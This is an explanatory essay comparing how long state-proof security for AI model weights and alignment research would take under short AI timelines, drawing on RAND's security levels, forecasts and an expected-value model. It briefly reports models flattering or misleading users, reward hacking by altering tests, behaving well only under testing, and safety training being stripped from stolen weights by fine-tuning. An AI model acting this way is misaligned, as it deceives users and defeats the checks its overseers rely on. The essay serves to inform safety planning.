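# Lead times of state-proof AI security and alignment research under short timelines

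## What state-proof security, alignment research and short timelines mean

AI security and AI alignment research are both part of the effort to make very capable AI systems safe. Security work protects a system from theft and tampering. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Both take time to produce anything that works, and there may not be much time left. A number of forecasters, and some of the companies that build AI, now expect systems able to replace the best human AI researchers within a few years, a view known in the field as "short timelines". If that view is right, which of the two efforts can produce working results in time?

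Some people argue that if timelines are short, the effort should go to security, because alignment research cannot mature in time. Others reply that security able to stop a determined state also takes years, since it depends on buildings, chips and vetted staff. The dispute is about lead times. A lead time is the time from deciding to do something until it works on a real system, not just until a design is published or an experiment looks promising.

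### Model weights and why theft is permanent

A trained AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model's outputs are good, so the weights contain everything the model has learned. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft by a nonprofit research organisation, supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves.

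Security specialists call such copying exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the place where its owner holds it. A developer cannot remedy the theft of weights the way a person can change a stolen password, because the copy works on the thief's own machines, the developer cannot switch it off, and the thief can pass it on. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

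The developer's safeguards, including alignment work on the model, also give little protection against a hostile party who has stolen the weights. Some safeguards, such as filters on requests, usage logs and staff who close abusers' accounts, cover only use on the developer's servers, so a thief avoids them by running the model elsewhere. Others are inside the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. But that training works by adjusting the weights, and whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training, here on examples in which the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than the original training, and hobbyists do it to models whose weights developers have published.

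The algorithmic insights behind a model, meaning its methods and know-how, can also be stolen or leaked separately from its weights. A rival with enough chips could use them to train a similar model, so a company could in principle guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats protecting these insights as a distinct problem with its own five levels of protection. Weights are one large digital object, terabytes in size for the biggest models, so a defender can at least watch for a transfer of that size. Insights are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation.

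### The five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers who attack at random |
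| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Many individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the operations that top states can run more than 100 times a year |
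| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most here. A company at SL3 is well protected against a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee with system access, but it should not expect to stop a state. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights and judged eight of them probably infeasible for criminal syndicates and less capable attackers, but feasible for states. An employee backed by an intelligence service is also a bigger problem than one acting alone, and RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and getting one's own candidate hired.

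Higher levels require different kinds of protection. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices, and outsiders test the defences. SL3 adds software interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them freely, and two independent layers of security in case one fails. At SL4, the developer isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL4 also calls for confidential computing where available, meaning hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated during use, even from the machine's operator.

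The top of the scale is also its least certain part. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. They disagreed especially about attacks that read secrets from a machine's physical emissions, and about whether states have a ready supply of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about). Most of the best evidence is secret. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks tends to understate the threat.

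### What "state-proof" promises

The working definition of "state-proof" security is that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. This roughly corresponds to SL5. A "top-priority" theft is one of the handful of cyber operations the state cares about most that year, but it is not as important to the state as the government's survival. The operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, some of them expert in human intelligence or physical break-ins. They might spend years and up to $1 billion on one target, and use access that the state has built up over decades.

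The two-year clause makes the standard stricter, because a state that fails can try again. If it makes five independent attempts in that time, a defence must have about a 97% chance of stopping each one to have an 85% chance of stopping them all. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt would have only about a 59% chance of stopping all five.

One objection to this definition is that no set of measures can meet it for a file in constant use. The measures that come closest, such as near-total isolation, would cripple the company's business, so managers would adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. If so, the lead time of state-proof security is infinite, at least for a company that keeps selling access to its best model. A second objection is that a state that came to see a rival's AI as decisive might mount a larger effort than any on record, which SL5 does not cover. These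 objections mean that "state-proof" describes a degree of security. Partial security is still worthwhile, because a theft that takes a state two years is much less damaging than one that takes it two weeks.

### Two jobs within alignment research

Arguments about how long alignment research takes often conflate two jobs with very different prospects. One is to fix known failures in present models. Today's models sometimes flatter their users, mislead them, or "reward hack", meaning they score well without doing the task, as when a coding model alters the tests its program has to pass. Researchers can observe and count these failures, so they can change the training and count again to see whether the change helped.

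The other job is assurance, which means having good grounds for trusting systems that are more capable than people. Counting failures works badly for this. If an AI system designs its own successor and no human expert can follow the design, nobody can reliably score the work. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. And a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to correct it and try again.

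Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made much the same distinction in *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders, the programs or models that score answers during training, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, by which he means AI much better than humans at almost everything. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while speeding up AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives a related reason for building an automated AI researcher, which is that it could also work on safety and alignment.

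If most of the labour for assurance is to come from AI systems nearly as capable as the ones that need checking, most of the work cannot start until shortly before its deadline, however early anyone decides to do it. Fixes for known failures and most security work do not have this problem.

### How short the timelines are

Forecasters who name different years may be forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, uses two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. Most people in this debate mean something close to this by automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little human labour. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. On 10 November 2026,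 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that the second will follow before 2028. They also thought that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the weights.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Their methods for turning this into a date give results more than a year apart. Their own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027.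 A simple extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of researchers' self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028.

The precision of these forecasts is more doubtful than their direction, so a plan that works only if one of the dates is exactly right is a poor plan. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the group had not settled why it was wrong. Its dates have also moved a good deal before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, had by April brought forward his median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

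Other forecasters have shortened their timelines too. Early in 2026, the podcaster Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI as good as the best humans at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his mind, because, he argued, AI research rewards the same persistent search through well-defined problems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) kept the forecast but granted that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do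 not slow down.

The longer estimates mostly reflect doubt about a feedback loop that fast forecasts rely on. In this loop, AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, so efficiently that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode hosted by Patel (2026). Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence in the loop. He gave about a 20% chance that it will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Lambert (2026) made a related argument in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments much easier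 to run, but that this will not make the models dramatically different in nature.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target and still need its staff.

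A team that decided in early December 2026 to start a two-year project would finish in December 2028. That would be a year or more too late if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027, and nine months after OpenAI's target, but about a year before 2030 and more than a decade before Erdil's median. Even Erdil, however, gives a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will exist before 2029, which is roughly when the project would finish.

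## The arguments about which work to start first, and a simple model of them

People who agree that timelines are short and security work is slow still disagree about whether to start with security. Some would start with it because engineers already know how to do it. Others would start with it because it is slow, and still others would drop it for the same reason. These arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another, and it helps to consider them separately before putting numbers on them.

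### Whether security needs new science

The optimistic case for security is that it is ordinary engineering on a large scale. Jeffrey Ladish made this case in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He thought that companies could protect their weights from top states without solving any new fundamental problems, whereas alignment researchers would have to do work without precedent. Specialists had already worked out good protections for each part of the system, from code to hardware. Some new research would still be necessary, for example on chips that protect model weights roughly as a phone's security chip protects its encrypted data.

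This claim is about whether the work can succeed, not how long it would take. A bridge takes years to build even though it needs no new physics. Ladish relayed an estimate of up to five years, and guessed that the effort would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Familiar methods do narrow the range of likely finishing dates, whereas an alignment breakthrough might come next year or never. If the deadline is ten years away, the predictable project is more likely to finish in time. If it is two years away, a predictable five-year project will be late, but an alignment breakthrough might still come in time.

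The contrast with alignment is also weaker than it looks, because fixing known failures in present models needs no new science either. The contrast holds only for assurance about systems more capable than people. Security has an assurance problem too. Companies normally test their defences by hiring specialists to break in, but Ladish pointed out that states are better at this than the best specialists for hire, and can also use methods that testers cannot, such as getting spies onto the staff. A company could install every measure on the SL5 list and still not know whether it had reached SL5. Strong motives and ample money don't guarantee security either. By Ladish's account, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter alone, and China still stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors first.

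### Why slow work has to start early

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, reached the same priority from nearly the opposite premise in *Why Security Comes First* (2025). Brundage argued that security should come first because so much of it is slow. Secure chips, secure data centres and security clearances take longer than the gap between generations of AI models. Safety work is mostly software and ideas, which AI can speed up more easily. A developer with a "safe-ish" model can use it to help make the next one safer, for instance by designing a better training process.

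Others also worried about lead times. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the infrastructure for protecting model weights probably takes many years to develop, because it needs new hardware, very different data centres and several rounds of trial and correction. He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) might be three or four years away, a crash programme to build that infrastructure had to begin at once. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warned that chip designs cannot change quickly and that security cannot be added at the end.

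These arguments are reasons to start security work sooner, but not to expect results sooner. If anything, they imply that results will come later, since the reason to start early is that the work takes longer. Neither Ladish's argument nor Brundage's establishes that security will be ready in time, though people who combine them can easily conclude this from "we know how to do this" and "we must begin now". Brundage wrote that companies were years from being able to withstand China or Russia even if they tried hard, and offered only a hope, without much basis, that the work could go as unexpectedly fast as the COVID vaccines did.

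The word "safe-ish" is also a weak point in Brundage's argument. Postponing alignment work until AI can do most of it makes sense only if that AI is trustworthy enough, and someone has to establish that beforehand. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expected automation to scale well where researchers have a number to improve, but found current models poor at conceptual work on alignment. Security isn't all physical work either, since much of it consists of finding and repairing flaws in software. Brundage briefly acknowledged both limits. He claimed that automating safety research later is more plausible than automating "some aspects" of security later, and he would rather that companies did both at once.

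### Whether to write off slow projects

Brundage argues for starting early because the work is slow, but others give up on it for the same reason. They argue that anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years should heavily discount every plan that takes several years, because the AI may arrive first. They often cite SL5 security, which they assume is five or more years away.

Nikola Jurkovic's recent writing shows how far this discounting can go. In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on 17 November 2026, he moved his median date for AGI to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. He thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He concludes that, in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI research accelerates, avoiding catastrophe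 would require drastic slowing or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months. He therefore recommends that people without technical skills, and plausibly many with them, do work that could have an effect within that time, such as persuading AI companies directly. A three-year building programme would take too long to fit this plan.

*Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), makes the same kind of calculation but finds that short timelines reduce the value of slow work much less. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the writing, the publisher's schedule and a year or more for readers to act on it. But he gives only about a 1-in-5 chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. He guesses that if someone's best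 option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

Ord and Jurkovic use the same method with different odds. In a reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, which would leave the book with only half its value. Short timelines justify a heavy discount only when the project is long relative to the forecast. Even a heavily discounted project can still be the better choice. One that loses half its value is still worth more than one that loses a tenth, if it was worth twice as much to begin with.

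### Whether AI can inherit unfinished work

The discount assumes that an unfinished project is worthless when the deadline comes. Vladimir Nesov (2025) disputed this for alignment research in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Suppose a line of theory would take human researchers decades, but AI systems take over the research in three years. People can then direct the AI systems to continue that work, and the further it has already come, the more precise those directions can be. If nobody has started it, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov had in mind highly theoretical subjects with no short-term use, such as the theory of how rational agents make decisions.

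Commenters on Nesov's post debated whether anyone would pick up the unfinished work. Jurkovic argued that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders choose it or leave the choice to the agents, so the researchers behind it need to win credibility with those leaders now. John Wentworth answered that outsiders could use publicly available models, as they do today. Lucas Teixeira doubted this because he expected companies that had automated research to keep most of their computing power. Another reader thought that short timelines still cut the value of such research by about a factor of ten, because it takes time away from work on current and imminent systems.

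Even at a tenth of its value, the research agenda has an advantage over a building, because researchers can hand an incomplete theory to an AI system in an afternoon. A half-built data centre still needs concrete, power and guards, which take time to put in place even if an AI takes over the project. AI could, however, continue security designs, audits and software much as it could a theory. Nesov's argument therefore supports alignment research most strongly, and within security it supports the work that exists on paper or in code.

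### A model of projects with a deadline

The arguments so far share a structure that a short formula can capture. Let *T* be the time until the deadline, *L* the project's lead time, and *V* the value of finishing before the deadline. Assume for now that finishing late is worth nothing. The expected value of the project is then

P(*T* > *L*) × *V* + *W*

where P(*T* > *L*) is the probability that the deadline falls after the project finishes, and *W* is the value of anything it delivers on the way. Ord's book is a case with *L* = 5 years, P(*T* > 5) = 0.8 and *W* = 0.

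The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. *V* is 100 for every project and *W* is zero. The last column is for shorter timelines, with the deadline twice as likely to arrive at any given moment. This squares each probability, because doubling the risk throughout a project has the same effect as running the original risk twice.

| Lead time | Chance of finishing in time | Expected value | Expected value with shorter timelines |
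|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.85 | 85 | 72 |
| 2 years | 0.55 | 55 | 30 |
| 3 years | 0.40 | 40 | 16 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 25 | 6 |

With the original probabilities, a five-year project has to be worth 3.4 times as much as a one-year project to deserve equal priority. Shorter timelines reduce the one-year project's expected value by 15% and the five-year project's by 75%, which raises the required ratio to nearly 12.

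Shorter timelines count against whichever work takes longer, whether that is security or alignment. They favour alignment if state-proof security takes five years and a useful alignment result takes two, but they favour security if alignment takes ten years and security takes three. Arguing for a focus on security because timelines are short therefore requires the premise that security is quicker. Ladish's argument does not include that premise, and Brundage comes close to denying it.

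The model also shows more exactly which work to start first. If a one-year project starts a year late, it finishes after two years, and its expected value falls from 85 to 55. The same delay reduces the two-year project's expected value from 55 to 40. In each case the loss is the chance that the deadline arrives during the extra year. Delay therefore does most harm to the project that would finish just before the deadline is likely to come, which on these numbers is the one-year project. The rule that slow work must start first is right when the deadline is further off. If everyone knew that the deadline was five and a half years away, a year's delay would make the five-year project worthless without reducing the one-year project's value. Brundage's advice was therefore better suited to someone with five years left than it is to someone with two.

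Moving every possible deadline a year closer has the same effect as starting a year late, and on these numbers the shorter projects lose more from it. The rule that short timelines penalise slow work therefore applies when a deadline becomes more likely at every moment, which is roughly how a forecast has changed if it now includes danger in each of the next few years.

The model also simplifies by assuming that *V* stays the same whatever the date. Arguably, longer timelines make security more important relative to alignment. With more time, researchers can find and repair more of the ways in which AI systems go wrong by accident, while hostile states can learn what is worth stealing or sabotaging and how to do it. Deliberate attack then becomes the larger part of the remaining danger. This depends on how fast researchers repair failures compared with how fast new ones appear, and nobody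 knows either rate for future systems. If this argument is right, long timelines favour security both by leaving time to build it and by raising its value, contrary to the usual slogan that short timelines call for security.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, takes up this question for AI safety work in general. It separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", the good that a given effort would do if that scenario came about. Short timelines raise leverage in some ways, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Longer timelines let people build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if the full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by the end of 2027.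 Someone working to prevent a takeover would then need to reduce the risk by 30–50% more in the short scenario to do equal good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may manage this, but that donors probably cannot, since large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. This adjustment matters less than the differences in the table, where lead time alone changes a project's value by a factor of three or more.

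### Security and alignment have different deadlines

The formula has a single deadline, but security and alignment each have their own. Security has to be ready by the time a model is valuable enough for stealing it to be a top priority, and alignment by the time people trust a model with consequential work, such as running AI research that nobody checks closely.

Aschenbrenner set a fairly late deadline for securing model weights. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 would help China little, but that stealing an automated AI researcher would let China automate its own AI research at once, even from far behind. He set a much earlier deadline for securing algorithmic insights, because he thought companies were already inventing the methods that AGI would use. He gave the United States 12 to 24 months to protect these insights, a period that ended in June 2026. *Implications of the AI Security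 Gap* (2025), by another member of Apollo Research's staff, judged that companies were further from reaching SL5 than from building models that would need it.

A model will probably be worth stealing before its developer is ready to trust it. Thieves do not have to wait for assurance that it is safe, and as Ladish observed, an actor willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it. Suppose that the probabilities in the table describe the alignment deadline and that the security deadline comes a year earlier. A two-year alignment project then has a 55% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year security project has a 40% chance.

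Developers also have more control over the alignment deadline than the security deadline. A company that doubts its model can keep people in charge of important decisions for longer, though it may lose ground to competitors. It cannot control when a foreign intelligence service tries to steal the model, and once a valuable model exists, the company can only protect it or delete it. But missing the security deadline may be easier to recover from. Security that arrives a year late still protects the next model, though not the weights that have already been stolen. How much this helps depends on whether the first stolen model is enough for the thief to catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks it is if that model is an automated AI researcher.

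Each kind of work can also shift the other's dates. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none, so good security could give alignment more time. But strict security also slows alignment research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* lists some of the ways: researchers wait for approval to run experiments, fewer of them can use the newest model, they may be unable to take large results out of the protected network, and they cannot freely use untrusted models to speed up their own work. The safety research that looked most promising under short timelines depends on wide access to the most powerful models, so strict security would slow it more than most. A security programme could therefore lengthen both the time available for alignment and the time alignment takes, and the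 model alone cannot show which effect is larger.

### How far extra effort moves the date

A project's lead time is of little use to a donor or government that doesn't also know how much sooner its contribution would get the project finished. A company may be about to do the work anyway, or the work may depend on a permit that more money can't speed up. An effort that doesn't bring the finishing date forward adds no expected value, however important the project is. On the invented numbers, cutting a five-year project to three years adds 15 points of expected value, and cutting a two-year project to one year adds 30.

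The calculation changes if a good outcome requires both kinds of work, and there are reasons to think it does. A thief can strip out a model's safety training, as Ladish's group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A misaligned model is a danger to its owner even if it is perfectly guarded. Suppose that security takes five years, alignment takes three, and both face the same deadline. Both are ready in time only if security, the slower one, is ready, which has a probability of 0.25. Cutting alignment to one year leaves that probability unchanged, while cutting security to three years raises it to 0.40. This gives Brundage's priority a firmer basis than slowness alone, and it holds whichever project is slower. This argument is weaker to the extent that each kind of work is useful without the other.

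How neglected the work is also matters. Brundage thinks companies have less incentive to invest in security than in safety, at least at the standard a state-level threat requires. Much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and a company that tightens its security alone may slow down while its rivals do not. Outside money or regulation could then achieve more in security, because companies will not make the investment unprompted. In a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term future), Ord credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with the related point that if the deadline comes early, people will have done less work on the problem in total, so each additional hour counts for more.

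That essay also gives a reason to wait. Work done long before a danger arrives often turns out to address the wrong part of it, and Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he also gave a reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, as each storey of a skyscraper rests on the one below, so adding workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

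AI progress is a newer reason to delay some research, which *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (2025) illustrates with space travel. A probe sent to another star in 2025 would probably arrive after one sent in 2040, because the later one would have better engines. Similarly, AI keeps reducing the time it takes to write the code for an experiment. The author judged that half of their own 2024 papers had been mistimed. They suggest assuming that coding time halves every year. A project would then take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so they think a researcher should be able to say why it must happen now.

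Waiting can reduce the labour a project needs but make it finish too late. If a project needs 12 months of engineering today but would need only 3 in two years, a researcher who waits saves nine months of labour but finishes after 27 months instead of 12. On the invented numbers, the chance of finishing in time falls from 0.85 to about 0.51. Waiting makes sense only if the researcher has something at least as useful to do in the meantime, or if the early version would be out of date by the time anyone needed it. The second condition often applies to alignment experiments, because a result about one year's models may not hold for the next year's. The concrete and guards for a secure data centre do not get cheaper in the way that engineering does.

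### What a project delivers before it is finished

The term *W* has been zero so far, which undervalues any project that delivers useful results in stages. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo proposed a national programme for reaching SL5 and argued that each of its measures would improve security even without the others. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's study of weight theft, recommended developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying them all. Companies could then keep working at their present speed and tighten their security quickly if a model turned out to be critical. The proposal includes small pilot data centres that could run and protect such a model in an emergency, though not train it. This preparation shortens the lead time that remains when an emergency begins, even if the full programme is years from completion.

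Suppose that a five-year security programme reaches SL3 after one year, SL4 after three and SL5 after five, and that SL3 is worth 20 out of a total value of 100, SL4 adds 30 and SL5 adds the remaining 50. With the original probabilities, the programme's expected value is 0.85 × 20 + 0.40 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 41.5, up from 25 when all its value came at the end. A three-year alignment project that delivers everything on completion has an expected value of 40, so the security programme is now slightly ahead. How a project divides into stages can matter as much as its lead time.

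The value of the early stages depends on which attackers one is most worried about. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security below SL5 is worth having because it reduces the number of parties that can steal a model. A government that steals one will probably try to keep it from terrorists, and may share it only with allies, so a single theft by a leading state would not necessarily make the model available to everyone. Aschenbrenner argued that defenders have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making, which in 2024 he thought was still well short of its maximum. But someone who mainly worries that China will steal an automated AI researcher should value SL3 very little. If SL3 is worth nothing, SL4 is worth 10 and SL5 the other 90, the programme's expected value drops to 26.5, and nearly all of it again depends on whether there are five years left.

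## Expert estimates of how long state-proof security takes

People who call state-proof security slow often say that it takes five years or more. The figure goes back to RAND (2024), which wrote in the summary of its study of weight theft that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It gave no range, probability or calculation. Most later estimates come from people who worked on that study or built on it, so how RAND reached its conclusions matters for them too.

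### How RAND reached its conclusions

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were information security specialists in national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

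The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at model weights. Most had already worked against real systems. RAND also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew from cases that aren't public.

RAND scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Experts gave their own estimates, commented on draft scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are what RAND called a "center of mass" of opinion rather than arithmetic averages, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted,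 such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something it had already done several times.

RAND used these scores to help assign defences to security levels. If an attack scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the level meant to stop that class had to include a defence against that attack. RAND then revised the lists of defences over several rounds with the experts.

The procedure concerns what attackers can do and what might stop them, and it does not produce an estimate of how long a defence takes to build. The five-year figure is therefore best read as an informal judgement by researchers who had talked at length with the people who would have to do the work. It deserves some weight, but much less than 32 separate estimates that agreed would.

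### What RAND said about time

RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". It judged that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using the products then on sale, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the SL5 measures. RAND had left out solutions that required novel research or might prove infeasible. The remaining work was development, and RAND said some of it might take years.

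RAND normally advises a company to complete one security level before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But it says companies that need to climb several levels within a few years may have to identify the higher-level measures that can't be sped up and start on them while still working on the lower levels.

Starting SL5 work early can shorten the schedule a good deal. In the earlier example, a five-year programme reaches SL3 after one year, SL4 after three and SL5 after five. If the SL5 measures take at most three years and do not depend on the lower levels, a company that starts them on the first day could in principle finish everything in three years. It would need enough staff to work on SL5 and the lower levels at the same time, and it would be spending money on SL5 before it was secure against ordinary criminals.

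RAND was much more optimistic about a shorter list. It recommended eight urgent measures, most of which a company could complete within about a year if it gave them priority:

- write a security plan that focuses on theft of the weights and unauthorised access to them;
- move all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems with controlled access;
- reduce the number of people who may access the weights;
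- harden the interfaces through which people use the model, so that nobody can copy the weights through them;
- set up a programme against insider threats;
- build several layers of security, in case one fails;
- hire outside specialists to attack the company's systems as realistic adversaries would;
- use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running.

RAND singled out confidential computing as harder than the rest. The experts strongly agreed that it was the right next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

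The one-year list and the five-year figure are compatible because they concern different attackers. Several of the eight measures, including the insider programme and the hardened interfaces, belong to SL3, and confidential computing belongs to SL4. A company that completed the list would still lack most of what RAND thought necessary against a state, such as a completely isolated network for the weights. Companies can therefore do a lot to improve AI security in a year, but this is little evidence of how long state-proof security takes.

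### How the five-year figure spread

Ladish quoted the five-year figure in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and credited it to RAND. At the time, RAND had published only a ten-page interim report, but Ladish had also talked to its authors, especially Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav. He said he didn't know enough to judge whether the figure was right, and he invited his audience to prove it wrong with a faster plan. His talk repeats RAND's estimate, though people who cite both sources may mistake it for a second one.

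The meaning of the figure also changed as people repeated it. RAND offered five years as an example, so the actual time could be shorter or longer. Ladish said "as long as five years", which sounds like an upper limit. He also applied the figure to some of the research and development, whereas RAND had included deployment. People who now say "five or more years" treat it as a lower limit. RAND's study does not support reading it as either limit.

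The cost estimate, a third of an AI company's budget, is Ladish's own guess, which he warned was not well calibrated. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but probably not to SL5. RAND also doubted that the slow work would happen unless someone actively asked for it. The five years would therefore end in 2029 only if someone started the work in 2024.

### From estimates to targets

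The next figure to circulate was "two to three years", from Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national security sprint, published by the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress). This is how long he thought the government would have to prioritise and coordinate the work. He wanted the White House to lead a cross-government process involving the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. The figure is easily misread as a faster estimate for SL5 because Nevo is one of RAND's own authors.

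The proposal gives no completion date for SL5. Nevo wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the United States would "still be years away" from being able to do it. His plan for secure data centres has three stages: a feasibility study, small prototypes and then full-scale construction at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Construction would have to wait for successful prototypes. For hardware, he asked for research to bring new security technology to at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the middle of a nine-step scale, where a component works in realistic test conditions but companies still have to turn it into a product.

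The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology started the SL5 Task Force in March 2025 to prepare AI companies for SL5. Two months later, the task force's co-leader, Lisa Thiergart, gave target dates in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart said the aim was to give US companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and "ideally shorter". Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late.

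The one-to-two-year figure is a deadline that Thiergart derived from the possibility that human-level AI was less than two years away, not an estimate of how fast anyone can build state-proof security. Thiergart said this left no time to bring the chip supply chain to the United States or to rely entirely on US citizens, and that government clearances were too slow for the industry, so the Task Force would have to find other protections. If those are weaker, companies could meet the deadline and still be unable to stop a state.

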